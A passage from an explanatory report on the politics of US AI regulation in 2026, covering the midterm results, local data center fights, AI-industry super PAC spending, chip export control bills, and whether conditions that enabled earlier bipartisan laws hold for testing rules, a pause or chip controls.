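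*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally favored stricter regulation but that both parties were divided internally. The failed bills showed these divisions. Trahan disagreed with other Democrats over preemption, and Hawley disagreed with Johnson over mandatory testing. None of the four proposals in the table had reached a recorded vote by the end of September, so their party gaps cannot be calculated. A vote might have shown a wide gap that was not visible from the list of sponsors.

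### What the midterms say about AI

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, but Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue. Both could be right, since an issue can come up in many races without deciding them.

The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy with Trump. The results therefore don't show that voters chose Democrats because of AI or approved of any particular bill. The AP-NORC poll, taken about five weeks before the election, found no Democratic advantage on AI.

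Technology stocks lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Some investors may have expected tougher regulation of AI, but a new Congress could also affect taxes, trade and company profits in other ways, so the fall is only rough evidence of how they expected AI policy to change.

The clearest effect of the election is that, from January, Republicans will no longer decide which AI bills reach the floor of either chamber. Cantwell is also likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. These changes remove the obstacle that Hawley and Blumenthal faced in September, but not the filibuster or Trump's veto. They also give more influence to Democrats who oppose preemption.

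### Data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, became a prominent issue in major election races in 2026. Opposition to them had been growing for years in both Republican and Democratic areas.

In 2023 Democratic primary voters in Prince William County, Virginia, rejected the head of the county board, who had supported a huge data center project, and nominated an opponent of the project. Republicans also nominated an opponent. In August 2025 the city council in St. Charles, Missouri, a mostly Republican area, paused new data centers for a year. The same month the council in Tucson, a Democratic city in Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center.

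People usually object to a data center because of its effect on their electricity bills, water supply or neighborhood. Someone can oppose a nearby data center without having any opinion on whether the government should test AI models. A company blocked in one county can build in another, so a local ban does little to limit frontier AI. These votes show that people in both parties will restrict part of the industry when it affects them locally, but not that they support the safety bills in Congress.

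Data centers could still become a partisan issue. In November 2025, Georgia Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centers were one complaint. If Democrats keep winning such races, voters may come to trust them more on the issue. Environmental arguments could also divide the parties, since Democrats in the AP-NORC poll gave environmental harm a higher priority than Republicans did. Complaints about household bills appeal more broadly. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the election was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

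### The position in December

In early December, members of Congress were planning for January, with their AI bills still awaiting action. House Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus devoted specifically to the dangers of advanced AI, though it also aims to keep the country competitive. A caucus is a voluntary group that can help members find cosponsors and agree on wording, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

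Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a more formal body, a joint committee of both chambers and both parties modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Such a committee might settle disputes between the House and the Senate earlier, which could have helped the Kids Online Safety Act. But the chairs of existing committees might resist it because they would have to give up some of their authority over AI. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, could meet the same resistance to their idea of a House select committee with subpoena power. Jeffries was reportedly open to that idea.

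Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whitesides rejects what he calls a "false choice" between banning AI and doing nothing. Democrats therefore agree that the government should act but disagree on how far it should go. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes preventing those harms as a focus for the party after the election.

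Republican leaders disagree about whether AI poses a serious problem. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had enough power over AI companies. Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China. Thune was more open to regulation and thought Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without losing the AI race, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Thom Tillis, the retiring Republican who cast the only vote to keep the pause on state AI laws in 2025, disputed Trump's use of the word "hoax" but wanted industry to take the lead on rules.

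Some of the sharpest critics of AI companies come from opposite ends of politics. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, spoke at the same conference on AI in September. But most voters hear more often from presidents and presidential candidates. Former President Barack Obama has urged Democrats who hope to run for president to develop a "very clear plan" on AI, so Democratic voters may soon hear a more distinct message from their party.

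## Do the conditions that held for earlier issues hold for AI?

How well AI meets the seven conditions depends on the proposed law. Republicans in Congress have responded very differently to rules on testing AI models, a ban on superintelligence, and limits on selling AI chips to China. The scores below use the same scale as the eleven earlier cases and describe early December 2026.

| Condition | Transparency and testing rules | Pause, or ban on superintelligence | Chip export controls |
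|---|---|---|---|
| No party owner | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Harm to both parties' voters | Present | Present | Present |
| Acceptable remedy | Partly | Absent | Present |
| Divided or willing industry | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Sponsor in skeptical party | Partly | Absent | Present |
| Low salience | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Trusted experts | Partly | Partly | Partly |

In the earlier cases, an acceptable remedy separated the agreements from the splits better than any other condition did, so that row matters most.

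### Ownership, harm and attention

Voters do not yet associate AI with either party. The AP-NORC poll in September found almost equal trust in the two parties on AI, and lawmakers' positions look similar on most AI questions. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide disagreement within a party, though, and the scores mix votes with public statements, which carry less political risk.

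Neither party owns AI as an issue yet, but that may not last, because Democrats are trying to claim it. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races running ads against technology companies or data centers. If voters come to see AI safety as part of that campaign, Republicans will have less to gain from helping to pass a law.

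AI clearly meets the condition that a risk could harm both parties' voters, though its harms might not all fall evenly. A cyberattack on hospitals or an engineered disease could hurt people in Republican and Democratic districts alike. Job losses might be less even. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least 10 percent of the tasks done by about 80 percent of American workers, with more exposure in higher-paid jobs. People in those jobs are more likely to have degrees, and graduates lean Democratic, so Democratic voters might feel the harm first, as they did with Covid-19.

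AI does not have low salience, though two results from the midterms seem to conflict on how much it mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1 percent of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The difference probably comes from the questions. Someone who voted mainly because of prices could still call AI a major factor, and would count only in the NBC figure.

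Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Few of them probably followed the debate over who should test frontier models, so lawmakers may still be able to negotiate those details without much public attention.

### Rules, pauses and bans

AI testing rules partly meet the condition that a remedy be acceptable to both parties. Many Republicans accept that AI companies should disclose how they manage risks, but they disagree more about mandatory tests. Josh Hawley sponsored a testing bill, while Ted Cruz objected to giving a new federal board the power to enforce standards. Negotiators can trade concessions on who runs the tests, how long they take and whether a company can appeal. Congress found an acceptable remedy for cybersecurity through similar concessions, though only by dropping security standards altogether.

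A pause is harder to soften, because its central demand is that companies stop. The best evidence of bipartisan support for one is a September Politico poll described in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026). Politico asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans said they would stop. Wilkins concludes that most people would end the whole AI buildout if they could, but the question was about a personal decision, not a law, and respondents had to assume there were signs of danger. Someone who saw no such signs in real life could answer "stop" and still oppose a pause.

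A ban on superintelligence has supporters on the right. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden, but none of the three is in Congress. In the Senate, the ban's best-known supporters will be Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, who was elected from Michigan in November. Both are on the left, and a ban would need Republican votes and Trump's signature, so the remedy condition fails for a ban, as it does for a pause.

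### Is there a substitute for frontier AI?

DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and its customers had little reason to care which gas cooled their refrigerators. Customers of frontier AI, however, are paying for capability, so a less capable model is a poor substitute.

Some supporters of a ban point to specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A set of such tools might satisfy a drug company, but not a company that wanted one system to write software, answer customers and manage its accounts. Developers could also keep selling their existing models during a pause, but they have raised money on the promise of better ones.

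Chip tracking is closer to the CFC case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for tracking processors. A company that already has such software loses less from a law that requires tracking. The announcement came three days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the threat of a law probably encouraged Nvidia, as it had encouraged DuPont.

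Safety testing could become a similar business if companies learned to sell audits or monitoring tools. That would create some support for testing rules, but it would not make up for what developers would lose in a pause.

### Who paid for the campaigns?

Rival parts of the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The spending figures below come from Gage and are based on federal records up to November 6.

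| Group | Main funders | What it wants | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding state AI laws | $27.9 million |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other employees; Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | $44.4 million, including the groups in the next row |
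| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less industry control over AI, with Democrats leading the opposition | Included above |

Public First probably accounted for most of the $44.4 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of its total in the general election, which leaves roughly $18 million for the primaries, so Public First's share would be about $33 million. This is only an estimate, because it combines figures from different counts. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

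Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts, in February and July, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

The networks' legislative aims are closer than their advertising war suggests. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarized by InternetUA in *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), Public First's donors favor mandatory testing and audits, while the OpenAI side favors lighter federal rules focused on transparency. Both could support a requirement to publish safety plans. Their disagreements over mandatory testing and state laws are harder to resolve. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to punish lawmakers who push state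 rules.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters opposed safety rules.

In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Gage credits the two smaller groups with defeating all eleven of their targets, but this counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. Democrats were gaining seats nearly everywhere, and Gage rightly warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that wave.

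### Allies for both parties, or one patron each

A divided industry can make agreement easier. A senator who votes for testing can point out that a leading developer wants it too, which weakens the claim that no company could comply. Public First and Leading the Future each run one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so politicians who support either group's approach can get help in either party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First. In July, its nonprofit started a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

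The same division could give each party its own major donor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). If Anthropic's allies mostly help Democrats while Brockman helps Trump, Republicans may see a testing bill as one company's attempt to burden its rivals. Public First wants to avoid this, but most of the candidates it helped elect in November were Democrats. The main exception was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

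Industry money can also discredit a cause, as Merck's did in the HPV dispute. In September the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, ran an investigation by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Industry funding gives skeptics a reason to ignore a group's warnings, even though it doesn't make those warnings wrong.

The industry condition partly holds for testing, because the industry is not united against it. The condition fails for a pause, because neither of the two large networks has made a pause its goal.

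### Republican sponsors without the president

AI safety rules have Republican sponsors in Congress, including Hawley and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. But the ozone treaty and the acid rain law each had a Republican president's support, while Trump opposes slowing AI down and has made the industry's growth a national priority.

Trump's opposition will matter more after January, when Democrats set the schedule in both chambers. A bill that united Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, but overriding Trump's veto would take at least 11, along with two-thirds of the House. Hawley might find three colleagues to join him, but he would have a much harder time finding 10 who will defy a president of their own party.

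The agreement that Trump and AI executives signed in September could let Republicans support AI rules without opposing him. According to Franzen, it called for external audits and oversight by companies' boards, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated some of its language. A bill requiring the audits would enforce something Trump had already endorsed. Congress has not tested whether he would accept such a bill, so the sponsor condition only partly holds.

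### What the experts agree on

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by 96 experts with backing from 30 countries, describes broad agreement that AI already helps criminals carry out scams and that developers understand little about how their models work inside. The contributors differed widely on whether people could lose control of AI within several years. Some considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the chance was modest but the harm serious enough to prepare for.

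A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 found the same spread. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 percent of those contacted took part, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

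Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI would change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that strengthening society's defenses would work better than restricting the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, worries much more than they do about people losing control of systems that pursue their own goals.

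Experts only partly agree about AI's risks, but their disagreement matters less for testing than for a pause in development. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another who puts it at 20 percent can both want independent tests, since the results would give each better evidence, but they would probably disagree about whether to stop development. Republicans' lower confidence in scientists since the pandemic could also make researchers' warnings less persuasive.

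### China as a reason to act and a reason not to

Many lawmakers in both parties want to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Such controls slow a rival without asking an American developer to slow down, and they fit the same national-security frame as the cybersecurity laws. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the main bill in the Senate. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, supports it and two related ones. Faisal describes what the three would do:

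- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** Companies could not sell China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also targets Chinese companies that use restricted chips remotely in other countries' data centers.
- **Chip Security Act.** The Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
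- **MATCH Act.** The government would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, and allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules.

In early December, the controls were close to becoming law. Banks got his bill into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its own version and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval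 needed to add all three bills to the final text, which leaders expected to release within days. Both chambers still had to vote on it.

Congress dropped a similar measure from the defense bill in 2025 after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now said it supported the bill. Nvidia may have changed its position only because it expected the bill to pass, so its support probably did not produce the agreement.

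The controls do have opponents. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defense bill should pass without them because they would harm the American chip industry. Senate Democrats have also used the issue against Trump, pressing him on it during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's September visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The controls could lose some Republican support if voters come to see them as a rebuke to the president.

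Rivalry with China is also the most common argument against a pause. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans alone pause for six months, their lead shrinks to three months. But if chip controls had first widened the lead to fifteen months, the same pause would leave them nine months ahead. Some safety advocates favor chip controls because a larger lead would give developers time to be careful.

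A senator who wants to win the race may prefer to keep the whole lead, so a vote for chip controls is weak evidence that the senator would accept limits on American companies. An agreement with China for both countries to slow down would answer the objection more directly, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Would a party fight produce a stronger law?

Supporters of AI regulation disagree about whether it should be a bipartisan issue. Public First thinks both parties must adopt AI safety as their own issue. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together would rather make the industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

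A serious argument supports their approach. A bill that needs both parties' votes usually loses the provisions that the more reluctant party dislikes. If one party campaigns on strong rules, voters know whom to reward or blame, and the other party may have to offer stronger rules of its own to compete.

Competition of this kind strengthened the Clean Air Act of 1970. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, was a leading contender to run against President Richard Nixon in 1972. Nixon proposed tougher air pollution controls in February 1970, and that spring the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organization published a report accusing Muskie of being soft on polluters. Muskie responded with a much stricter bill, which required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent by the mid-1970s. Carmakers said they lacked the technology, but the Senate passed the bill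 unanimously and Nixon signed it.

Nixon and Muskie both wanted credit for cleaner air, which made it a valence issue. AI safety would become one only if Republican leaders also wanted credit for new rules. As long as Trump calls the danger a hoax, his party can compete by promising fewer rules. Politicians trying to outdo each other can also promise more than is possible. The government postponed the deadlines for cutting car emissions several times, and the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide arrived only in 1980 and 1981.

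Party-line laws are also easier to undo, though some survive. Republicans cut many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies three years after Democrats passed them. The Affordable Care Act survived in 2017, when the Senate rejected the last version of the repeal bill 51 to 49, partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance. An AI safety law would probably have fewer defenders, because its benefits, like those of the Y2K repairs, would be hard to see.

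Democrats cannot pass a party-line AI law over Trump's veto before 2029. Until then, competition could still help by making companies expect a tougher law later. DuPont preferred a treaty to the stricter American rules it expected, and AI companies might likewise accept mandatory testing in 2027 if they thought the alternative was a harsher law under a Democratic president.
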